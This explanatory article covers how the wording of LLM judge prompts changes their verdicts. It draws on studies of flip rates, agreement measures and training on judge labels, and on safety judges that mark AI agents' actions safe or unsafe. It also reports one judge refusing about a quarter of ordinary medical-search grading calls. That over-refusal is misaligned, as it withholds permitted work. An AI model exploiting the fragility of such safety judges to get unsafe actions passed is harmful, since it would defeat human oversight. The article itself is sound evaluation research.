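# How the wording of judge prompts changes the verdicts of language models

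## What a judge prompt contains and where its verdicts go

A *judge* is a large language model used to assess the work of other language models. It receives an answer and instructions for assessing it, and returns a *verdict*, which can be a score, a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges because most of what chat systems write has no answer key. A short program can check a sum but not whether a summary is coherent, and older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, do poorly on open-ended writing. People can assess such writing, but they are slow, and few projects can afford to have them assess hundreds of thousands of answers.

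The *judge prompt* is the judge's instructions, meaning everything it receives except the material it has to assess. People may later edit this text, perhaps to close a loophole or only to make it read better, and their edits can change the verdicts, sometimes substantially. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports agreement falling from 0.89 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when only the phrasing varied.

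The practice is a few years old. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices between pairs of replies, and trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic on the result. In 2023 judges became a common tool for evaluation. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score summaries and dialogue, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on chat answers with those of people. Liu and colleagues worried about using such scores as a training signal, because their judge favoured machine-written summaries even where people preferred the human ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless trained models directly on a judge's scores against written marking standards, or *rubrics*. New variants of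 the method were still appearing in November 2026, including *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

### The parts of a judge prompt

The table shows a short, invented judge prompt for scoring a system's answers to household questions. The judge would receive only the right-hand column, followed by a question (here, whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer) and the answer to score.

| Part | Text the judge receives |
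|---|---|
| Task description | You will read a question from a member of the public and an answer from an AI system. Score the answer from 1 to 3. |
| Criteria | Consider whether the factual claims are correct, and whether the reader could act on the answer without further help. |
| Score anchors | 3: every claim is correct and the reader knows what to do. 2: the main claim is correct, but a needed detail is wrong or missing. 1: the main claim is wrong, or acting on it could cause harm. |
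| Exemplar | Question: How long do hard-boiled eggs keep? Answer: About a week. Score: 2. The answer leaves out that the eggs must stay in the fridge. |
| Reference answer | You can refreeze chicken that thawed in the fridge. Throw away chicken that sat at room temperature for more than two hours. |
| Output format | First explain your judgement in two sentences. Then write the score on its own line. |

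The criteria and the score anchors together make up the rubric. A *score anchor* describes what an answer must be like to earn a given score. Without anchors, the judge has to supply its own distinction between a 2 and a 3. An *exemplar* is a worked case with its verdict shown, and it can introduce rules its author didn't intend. The egg example implies that an answer loses a point for leaving out storage conditions, which no criterion mentions. The reference answer changes with every question, while the rest of the prompt normally stays fixed. The output format also determines whether the reasoning or the score comes first. That order may matter, because a language model generates text in sequence, so an explanation can affect the score only if it comes before it.

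Published prompts include more or fewer of these parts. The default prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for scoring a single answer names six factors, from helpfulness to level of detail, and calls for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. It has no anchors at all, so nothing in it distinguishes a 6 from a 7. Liu and colleagues took one quality at a time, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and had the model itself turn the criteria into a list of evaluation steps, which then became part of the prompt. A judge prompt can therefore contain text that no person wrote. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a fuller template with an anchor for each of five scores, and wrote its contents as

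P = (T, I, [A], R)

where T is the task description, I the item under assessment, A an optional reference answer and R the rubric. They held I constant and changed the other parts. Most experiments on judge wording share that design: the answer stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the prompt or from the judge's own inconsistency.

Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judge's task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates *holistic* rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, from *analytic* ones, which score each quality separately, and *atomic* ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The invented prompt falls between the first two because it names two qualities but asks for one score, leaving the judge to decide how to weigh them. An atomic version would ask "Is every factual claim correct?"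 and "Does the answer tell the reader what to do?", and a formula would combine the answers.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one answer alone, on a scale that can have as few as two levels, such as accept and reject. In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. To make the household prompt pairwise, its author would drop the scale and the anchors, ask which answer is better, and decide how to handle ties. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that force a choice, prompts that allow a tie, and prompts that distinguish "both good" from "both bad".

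A direct comparison can pick up differences too small to show in two separate scores. But the number of pairs to judge grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and thirty make 435. Pointwise judging needs only one verdict per answer, though Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to fluctuate more when the judge model changes. In pairwise judging, the judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent results in only 65% of cases, so in their main experiments they counted a win only if an answer won in both positions.

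Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs can give different results, even with the same judge and criteria. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer that scores 5 alone may lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4. Pairwise choices also may not give a consistent ranking, because a judge that picks A over B and B over C will not always pick A over C.

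### From a verdict to a trained model

A benchmark averages the judge's verdicts, and anyone who doubts the average can run the evaluation again. In *AI feedback training*, a judge supplies preferences or scores in place of people, and its verdicts are used to train another model.

Constitutional AI turns a judge's verdicts into labels. Bai and colleagues started with a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply and had the model under training write two replies, A and B. They put the conversation and both replies into a multiple-choice template with one written principle, such as a question about which reply is less harmful, and placed a few worked examples in front. The judge then had to complete the line "The answer is". Bai and colleagues used the probability the judge gave to each option, rather than a single letter, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. If a judge gives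 A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the label becomes 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

That label was combined with 182,831 others of its kind and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues used this collection to train a *preference model*, a separate model that scores any reply by how far the labels would favour it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant step by step so that its replies scored higher. The judge is not used at this stage, so its prompt affects the assistant only through the pattern it left in the labels.

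By the same arithmetic, one edit can affect thousands of labels. The judge prompts drew on 16 principles, one picked at random for each comparison, so if the draw was even, each principle was used for about 11,400 labels. Rewording one principle before the run would have changed the prompt behind all of those labels, and rewording the shared template would have changed the prompt behind all 182,831. Human labelling is messier but safer in this respect, because an annotator who misreads the instructions spoils only their own share of the labels, and another may err in the opposite direction. A model judge is given the same wording every time, so if that wording biases its verdicts, the bias repeats and collecting more labels doesn't average it out.

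Bai and colleagues used this deliberately. Some of their trained models had become overly harsh when answering harmful requests, so they rewrote principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory replies. They had the impression that the assistant's behaviour improved, but they give no measurement of it.

The route in *Rubrics as Rewards* is shorter, because the judge's score is itself the reward. For about 20,000 medical prompts, Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write between 7 and 20 weighted criteria each. The model under training wrote 16 responses to every prompt and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. In one version the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

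reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one earns 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. Training then makes the better-scoring responses in each group of 16 more likely. A single pass over the prompts would produce 320,000 scored responses. If someone edits the judging instructions halfway through, the model trains towards a different target from that step on.

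The contents of a judge's prompt affect the model trained on its verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores reached 23.9%. When the judge was given a rubric for each prompt, written by a model that had seen a reference answer, the result rose to 35.9%. Adding a whole rubric is a far bigger change than rewording a sentence. The test also uses rubrics, so it may favor a model trained with them, though a gap of twelve points is hard to explain by that alone.

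### Measuring agreement and measuring change

Before trusting a judge, developers usually compare its verdicts with human labels on a test set. Suppose people and a judge each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 72 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 12 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which the two match, here 72 + 12, or 84%. It depends heavily on which verdicts are counted. Zheng and colleagues reported that, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%.

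Percentage agreement also flatters a judge when one label is common. A judge that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would match people on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table both sides accept 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0.

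For scores on a scale, the usual measure is *rank correlation*, which compares the order in which two raters place the answers. The most common form, Spearman's, runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the correlation is 0.9. Real values tend to be lower. Liu and colleagues reported 0.514 on summaries, well above earlier automatic methods. A judge that adds a point to every score keeps the same rank correlation, because the order doesn't change.

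Any measure of agreement describes a judge under one prompt. To see what an edit does, a tester runs the old and new prompts on the same answers and counts the verdicts that differ. If 14 of 100 change, the *flip rate* is 14%. Some of those would have changed anyway, because judges do not always give the same verdict on identical input. Running the old prompt twice measures this *repeat noise*. If it is 5%, subtracting it from the flip rate leaves an *excess flip rate* of 9%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) defines the excess flip rate this way for judges that mark the actions of AI agents safe or unsafe. It is most informative for an *equivalent rewrite*, a rewording meant to ask for exactly the same judgement, where it would ideally be zero.

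A flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the changes. If seven of fourteen flips are towards acceptance and seven are towards rejection, the total number of acceptances stays the same. If twelve are towards acceptance and two are towards rejection, the judge accepts 90 answers instead of 80, which is a *directional shift*.

Such a shift may not change the judge's overall agreement with people. Suppose that six of the twelve new acceptances correct earlier mistakes and six introduce new ones, and that the two new rejections also split evenly. Agreement is then still 84%, although kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.38. These numbers are invented, so they show only that this is possible. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that a judge can match people well in aggregate while changing its verdicts on individual items. Across the 182,831 comparisons behind Constitutional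 AI, a ten-point shift would have moved about 18,000 labels in the same direction. A person approving a change to a judge prompt needs to know whether a reasonable-looking edit to a real prompt can bias the labels in one direction while aggregate agreement stays high.

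## Measuring a wording effect apart from the judge's own noise

The flip rate between two wordings includes repeat noise, because a language model usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but small arithmetic differences on the servers that run it can still change the result. To separate this noise from the effect of the wording, the basic experiment has the judge assess the same items twice under each wording, which gives four verdicts per item.

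Bellibatlu and colleagues use this design and express the result as a difference in agreement:

change in agreement = agreement across wordings − agreement on a repeat

This is the excess flip rate with the sign reversed, so an excess flip rate of 20% is a change of −0.20.

### What the difference captures

Take a single item. Let pₖ be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability that it returns k under the second. If the runs are independent, the chance that two of them match is the chance that both return the same verdict, added up over all possible verdicts:

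agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

agreement on a repeat = ½ (Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²)

The repeat figure is an average because each wording has its own repeat. Since (pₖ − qₖ)² equals pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ², subtracting the second line from the first gives

change in agreement = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

For a whole test set, the expected result is the average of this quantity over the items. It is zero if the two wordings give identical probabilities on every item, and negative otherwise. In real experiments the result is sometimes slightly positive, but only because of sampling error.

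Suppose a judge accepts an answer with probability 0.9 under the old wording and 0.7 under the new one. Verdicts under the two wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. Two runs with the same wording agree 82% of the time under the old wording and 58% under the new one, an average of 70%. The rewording lowers agreement by only 4 percentage points from that average. Yet over many such answers, the share the judge accepts falls from 90% to 70%, which would be a very large change in a set of training labels.

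For accept-or-reject verdicts, the loss in agreement on an item looks small because it is the square of the change in acceptance probability, and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. A judge with no noise accepts any given item with probability 0 or 1, so that probability changes by either 0 or 1, and squaring makes no difference. If such a judge switches from accepting to rejecting 20 answers in 100, the acceptance rate again falls by 20 points, but the average loss is 0.20. The same fall in acceptance rate therefore produces one-fifth of the loss when the judge is noisy.

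Squaring also removes the sign, so this measure, like the plain flip rate, doesn't show which wording makes the judge accept more often. To find out, a tester has to compare the acceptance rates under the two wordings, which the same four runs already provide.

The plain flip rate, before any subtraction, is more useful than the excess flip rate as an upper limit on the shift in acceptance rate, because that shift can't exceed the share of verdicts that differ. In the example, the flip rate across wordings is 34%, which is above the 20-point shift, but the excess flip rate is only 4%. A small excess flip rate rules out a large shift only if the repeat noise is also small.

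Repeating both wordings also matters. If the example is reversed, the old wording has an acceptance probability of 0.7 and the new one 0.9. A tester who repeats only the old prompt finds that the judge agrees with itself 58% of the time and with the new wording 66% of the time. The excess flip rate is then −8 percentage points, because verdicts change less often when the old prompt is reworded than when it is repeated.

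### Results from 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the four-run design to 880 items in four tasks. Depending on the task, the judge decides whether a statement is true (factuality), rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages for a search query, or picks the better of two chat answers (preference). The preference task has 130 items and the others have 250 each. In the two pairwise tasks, the judge sees every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right only half the time.

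Each task has five short instructions, all meant to ask the same thing. For factuality, one begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?" Five instructions make ten possible pairs, and each item receives one pair. That leaves about 25 items per pair in the larger tasks, enough to estimate the effect of a typical rewording but too few to estimate the effect of any particular one precisely. The judges were 25 models from eight developers, none of them OpenAI, and all but one ran at a temperature of zero.

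| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Mean loss in agreement | Larger than 0.02 after grouping by developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

All four losses in the last column differ from zero by the usual statistical tests, but that is weak evidence of a problem, because the expected value is negative whenever two wordings differ in their effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether each loss exceeded 0.02, which they treated as the smallest loss that matters in practice. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They also grouped the judges by developer, because models from one developer share training data and methods and so aren't independent evidence.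 Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. If every judge counted separately, all four tasks would pass the 0.02 test. With the grouping, preference narrowly fails and relevance fails by a wide margin.

The number of judges varies because the table leaves out any judge that agreed with itself on less than 90% of a task's items, or that completed too few of them. Without this cut-off, a noisy judge can look stable. On one of its two hosts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same coherence score on 62.8% of items after a rewording and on 63.0% when the prompt was identical. Its measured loss of 0.002 would make it look almost perfectly stable, even though it changes more than a third of its scores when the prompt stays the same. Including the noisy judges lowers the average coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158.

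Coherence loss also varies widely among the judges in the table, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, though model size did not predict stability within the one family that allowed a comparison. A test of a single judge on a single task is often too small to be conclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated that for 36 of the 87 usable combinations of judge and task, the test could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one observed. A loss of 0.01 on 250 items therefore doesn't show that a rewording is harmless.

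Coherence stands out partly because it is scored on a five-level scale, where a small shift in the judge's assessment can change the score. Most of the coherence scores that changed moved by a single point. To check how much the scale matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and recalculated. The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so about 59% of it came from the width of the scale, though a different dividing line would give a different share. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality, down from about three times. The smaller losses on two-way tasks may understate how much the judge shifted, because it can become much less confident in a yes without changing its verdict.

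The measured wording effect also depends on how the judge is run. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls and again through an *agent harness*, the software that wraps a model to let it carry out longer tasks. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, and agreement on a repeat fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured wording effect, which is the gap between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the share of scores that differed between wordings had doubled. Across the four tasks, the estimate was between 40% and 86% smaller in the harness. This is one model in one harness, but it is a good reason to test a judge in the setting where it will be used and to report repeat agreement next to the wording effect.

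These results replace an earlier version of the benchmark whose data Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. That version reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 61.3% of its coherence scores after a rewording, but it had no repeat runs to show how much of that was noise. In its pairwise tasks the correct option always came first, and twelve of the thirteen judges answered "A" every time. Their perfect stability scores therefore couldn't show whether they had read both options carefully or ignored them.

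One factuality prompt in the old version also asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other prompts. A judge that answered both wordings correctly was therefore counted as having changed its verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed the fault because the apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested a defect in the test. In a later version, with three judges from Anthropic, they concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They have withdrawn that claim too, since with 25 judges the two matter about equally.

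The current version still lacks an independent rating, by a person or a model, of whether its pairs of instructions are equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues print all twenty instructions, and the wording within each task is close. But one relevance prompt introduces the query near its start and another almost halfway through, so some of the measured effect may come from layout.

### Comparing majority verdicts

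Another way to deal with noise is to run each wording many times and compare the most common verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) did this on a small scale with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. At a temperature of zero, that share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so some of this variation may come from the models preferring one position.

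For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt, meant to be equivalent, and ran both prompts 20 times with each of two related judge models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Taking a majority over 20 runs removes much of the noise, but on the harder questions even a 15-run majority matched the 50-run majority only 90% of the time. The study did not test how often the majority would change if the same prompt were run another 20 times. The result is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 49%, and that range assumes the 20 cases were independent, which they were not, because both models judged the same ten questions. The answers were also close in quality by design, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and close comparisons are the easiest to overturn.

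### Why some studies find much larger effects

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from researchers at the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports much greater instability. They ran each of 33 combinations of dataset and judging task with five judge models and five wordings, for 825 conditions. The wordings were an original prompt and four rewordings that Claude 3 Opus wrote and people reviewed. The main measure is *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Each wording counts as a rater, so a kappa of 1 means that the judge gives the same verdicts with all five wordings.

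The Upwork researchers set two baselines. In the first, they ran an unchanged prompt five times on 100 samples per model, at a temperature close to zero, and got a kappa of 0.89. In the second, ten people scored 650 items using the same reworded instructions, with at least three people per item, and reached 0.80. The judges' verdicts agreed far less across the five wordings. The headline figure is 0.24, although the paper's breakdown by task and model averages 0.40 and is easier to interpret. Verdicts were most consistent when judges checked whether an answer was grounded in evidence (0.69), and least consistent when they rated the overall quality of a dialogue reply (0.26).

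The human baseline ranges from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the measure of agreement, and the researchers rescaled all the measures to lie between 0 and 1, which may raise some of the values. People agreed more consistently than the judge models even though the comparison was harder for them, since their baseline includes disagreements between different people and each model only had to agree with itself.

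The fixed-prompt baseline shows how easily noise could be mistaken for a wording effect. When the researchers kept the prompt the same and raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about as low as when they changed the wording at a temperature near zero. Without the baseline, a tester who reworded a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and saw a kappa of 0.39 might attribute all of the disagreement to the new wording.

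A kappa of 0.40 can't be compared directly with a loss of 0.057 or 0.181, because the two measures are on different scales. Suppose a rewording changes 10 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts, five in each direction, and the judge has no noise. The loss in agreement is 0.10 however often the judge says yes, but kappa is 0.80 if it says yes to half the items and 0.44 if it says yes to 90 of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false statements, which keeps kappa high. A question such as whether a chat reply is understandable probably gets a yes most of the time, so a few changed verdicts lower kappa sharply.

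Fleiss' kappa also treats a change from 4 to 5 as just as large a disagreement as a change from 1 to 5. On the coherence task, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when scores are close, and the median judge's kappa across two wordings was 0.82. That judge would look far less stable on a measure that counts only exact matches.

Some figures also depend on the number of wordings. If each of four rewordings independently changed 10% of verdicts, each would match the original on 90% of items, but all four would match it on only about 66%. Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs of wordings, so adding more of them doesn't automatically lower it. However, one wording that produces unusual verdicts, out of five, still affects four of the ten pairs. The tasks also differ. Several in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* use five- or ten-point scales and ask about loosely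 defined qualities, such as whether a reply is interesting.

The largest problem may be that some of the rewordings change the task. The original prompt for overall quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. One supposed equivalent lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A careful person could give different scores under these instructions, and agreement on overall quality was only 0.28. In the prompts that compare an answer with a reference, some versions describe all five score levels and others describe only the top and bottom ones. People rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task at an average of 76 out of 100, which is good but well short of interchangeable.

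Loose rewording can't explain all of the low agreement. The prompts for judging correctness keep nearly the same requirements throughout, including that numbers and dates must match, yet their agreement still averaged only 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. The wording effect is real, but 0.40 is a poor estimate of what a light edit to a well-specified prompt would do. The losses that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured are closer to that case.

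The Upwork researchers also checked whether rewording changed the conclusions that someone might draw from the scores. On three datasets with human ratings, they compared the original prompt with the wording that correlated best with people, and the correlations differed by no more than 0.02. Rankings of the models under test were less predictable. Between pairs of wordings, 43.3% of rank positions changed on one question-answering dataset, while on one dialogue dataset the order never changed. So individual scores can move a lot while the judge's overall match with people hardly moves, and whether the movement affects a ranking depends on the task. (The researchers go on to combine verdicts from several wordings to reduce the instability.)

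### Whether rigid answer matching explains the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in language models comes from crude grading. A model that answers "fifty years" when the answer key has "50 years" may lose marks with a program that compares words. Rewording a question can therefore change a model's score by changing how it phrases its answers, even if its knowledge stays the same.

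In one study, researchers gave seven models twelve wordings of the questions in six benchmarks, and graded the answers both by fixed rules and with a judge. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the fixed rules. The standard deviation across wordings was 0.28 under those rules and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. The fixed rules did about as well as the judge on mathematics problems, where they could recognise equivalent expressions. This supports the idea that the variation came from the grading.

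Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models that answered the questions but kept the judge's prompt fixed within each benchmark, so their experiment doesn't test whether judges are sensitive to wording. Their judge also had the easy task of deciding whether an answer matched a known correct one. They got similar results on the science questions when they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but that changed only the model and not the wording of its prompt.

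Still, a version of the objection could apply to judges. If a judge writes a sentence instead of a single letter, the program that reads the verdicts may be unable to parse it. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, so a rewording that changed only the format could look like a change of judgement. But on coherence, the task with the largest loss, no judge produced unreadable output more than 0.8% of the time, so parsing failures can't explain the loss of 0.181.

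The objection is stronger for relevance, where Gemma 4 31B gave unreadable output 9.2% of the time and its measured loss was only 0.040. Unreadable output lowers the repeat figure too, so it distorts the difference only if one wording produces more of it. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output was unreadable 32.7% of the time under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. The reason may be that the relevance prompts differ in how firmly they require a single letter. The same judge also refused about a quarter of the relevance calls, which concerned medical searches. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded refusals from the agreement figures, and they don't treat this judge's loss of 0.158 as evidence about wording. A tester who counts refusals, unreadable output and changed verdicts together could easily attribute such a loss to wording by mistake.

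Another of Hua and colleagues' results complicates their case. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which they take as a sign of stability. On the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the model got the question right, and this share was 48% among the hardest science questions. Rigid matching can't be the cause, since people did the marking. Average accuracy stayed nearly constant while these individual answers changed.

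## Writing the criteria: rewordings that should not matter and changes that should

A judge that returned the same verdict for every answer would have a flip rate of zero, so stability alone can't show that a judge applies its rubric. Weng and colleagues therefore set two requirements for their agent-safety judges. Verdicts should stay the same when a rewrite keeps the meaning of the policy, and they should move in the direction of the edit when the policy is made stricter or more lenient. A judge that ignores the policy meets the first requirement but fails the second.

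Anyone who edits a judge prompt relies on both halves of this standard. They expect the labels to stay the same when they only tidy the prose, and to become stricter when they close a loophole, by as much as the new wording calls for.

### Equivalent rewrites of a safety policy

Weng and colleagues started from a policy that lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as facilitating fraud or sharing user data beyond what the user authorised. The judge received the policy and a record of what an agent did, taken from ASSEBench or R-Judge, two public collections with human labels. A language model rewrote the policy in five ways, and three annotators confirmed that the rewrites meant to be equivalent had kept its meaning. The table shows what each type of rewrite does to the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

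| Type of rewrite | Result | Meant to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Yes |
| Exception placement | Opens by calling sharing acceptable after authorisation, then calls any other sharing a violation | Yes |
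| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | No |
| Safe conduct first | Opens with what a well-behaved agent does, then describes unsafe sharing | No |

Four small, inexpensive models judged between 200 and 500 records each at temperature zero. Each judge also received the original policy three times, to measure repeat noise. The next table gives that noise and the excess flip rate for each type of rewrite.

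| Judge | Repeat noise | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception placement | Weaker obligation | Safe conduct first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on verdicts, except with Gemini 3 Flash. Moving an exception without changing its content had more effect, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond noise. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, moving an exception had a larger effect than weakening "must not" to "should avoid", which changes the meaning.

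The highest flip rate among the equivalent rewrites is Gemini's 10.4% for sentence structure, but it was 2.1% when Weng and colleagues later collected new data, perhaps because Google had updated the model. Gemini also often returned verdicts that the researchers' program couldn't read. Its average flip rate over the three equivalent rewrites is 7.6% if those verdicts are excluded and 26.6% if they all count as flips.

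DeepSeek's sensitivity to exceptions held up better, at 9.5% in the new data, 7.2% under a second policy with a different structure, and 4.1% on a third collection of records. The ranking of the judges changed between policies. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average effect of the four under the original policy (1.1%) and the largest under the second (6.1%). A judge's stability under a published policy is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under a different policy.

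Weng and colleagues acknowledge that putting an exception first may change which duty stands out. They still count the resulting flips as failures, because the order of clauses in their policies implies no priority and the judge should apply the whole policy. In their example, the original clause forbids unauthorised sharing and leaves authorised sharing to the other criteria, whereas the rewrite states that authorised sharing is acceptable. A careful reader could take that as permission even where the sharing violates another criterion. The annotators agreed unanimously that the rewrites were equivalent, but that claim is easiest to dispute for this type of rewrite.

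Such flips can correct a judge's mistake or introduce a new one, as two cases show. In the first, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called this unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe after the exception was moved to the front. In the second, an agent republished public-health material in a blog post, which the human labels treat as safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed under the original policy and under the rewrite of its sentence structure. Under both the synonym rewrite and the version with the exception moved, it called the post unsafe and cited copyright. The correction and the new mistake would cancel out in aggregate agreement with the human labels.

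### Flips on clear cases

Each record in ASSEBench has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of flips occurred on clear records under an equivalent rewrite, where neither the policy nor the case justified a new verdict. Excluding the exception rewrites lowers the range to 15% to 34%.

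These are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts. On the clear records, equivalent rewrites changed between 2.7% and 6.5% of verdicts beyond noise. If each judge's flips had been spread evenly across its records and the five rewrites, between about 30% and 45% of them would have been on clear records under an equivalent rewrite. Compared with that baseline, clear cases weren't especially fragile, but they weren't much safer than ambiguous ones either. The shares also include repeat noise. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger judge, had a share of 31% even though it had no flips beyond that noise under equivalent rewrites.

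Wording affected these judges' verdicts about as much on the clear records as on the borderline ones, which people would also disagree about.

### From a strict policy to a lenient one

To test whether judges respond to changes that should matter, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of conduct. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe if the agent had clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. Each judge assessed 200 ASSEBench records under both policies.

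| Judge | Verdicts changed, all records | 150 clear records | 50 ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 398 changed verdicts, 397 went from unsafe to safe. Noise would have produced changes in both directions, so this is strong evidence that the judges respond to what the policy means.

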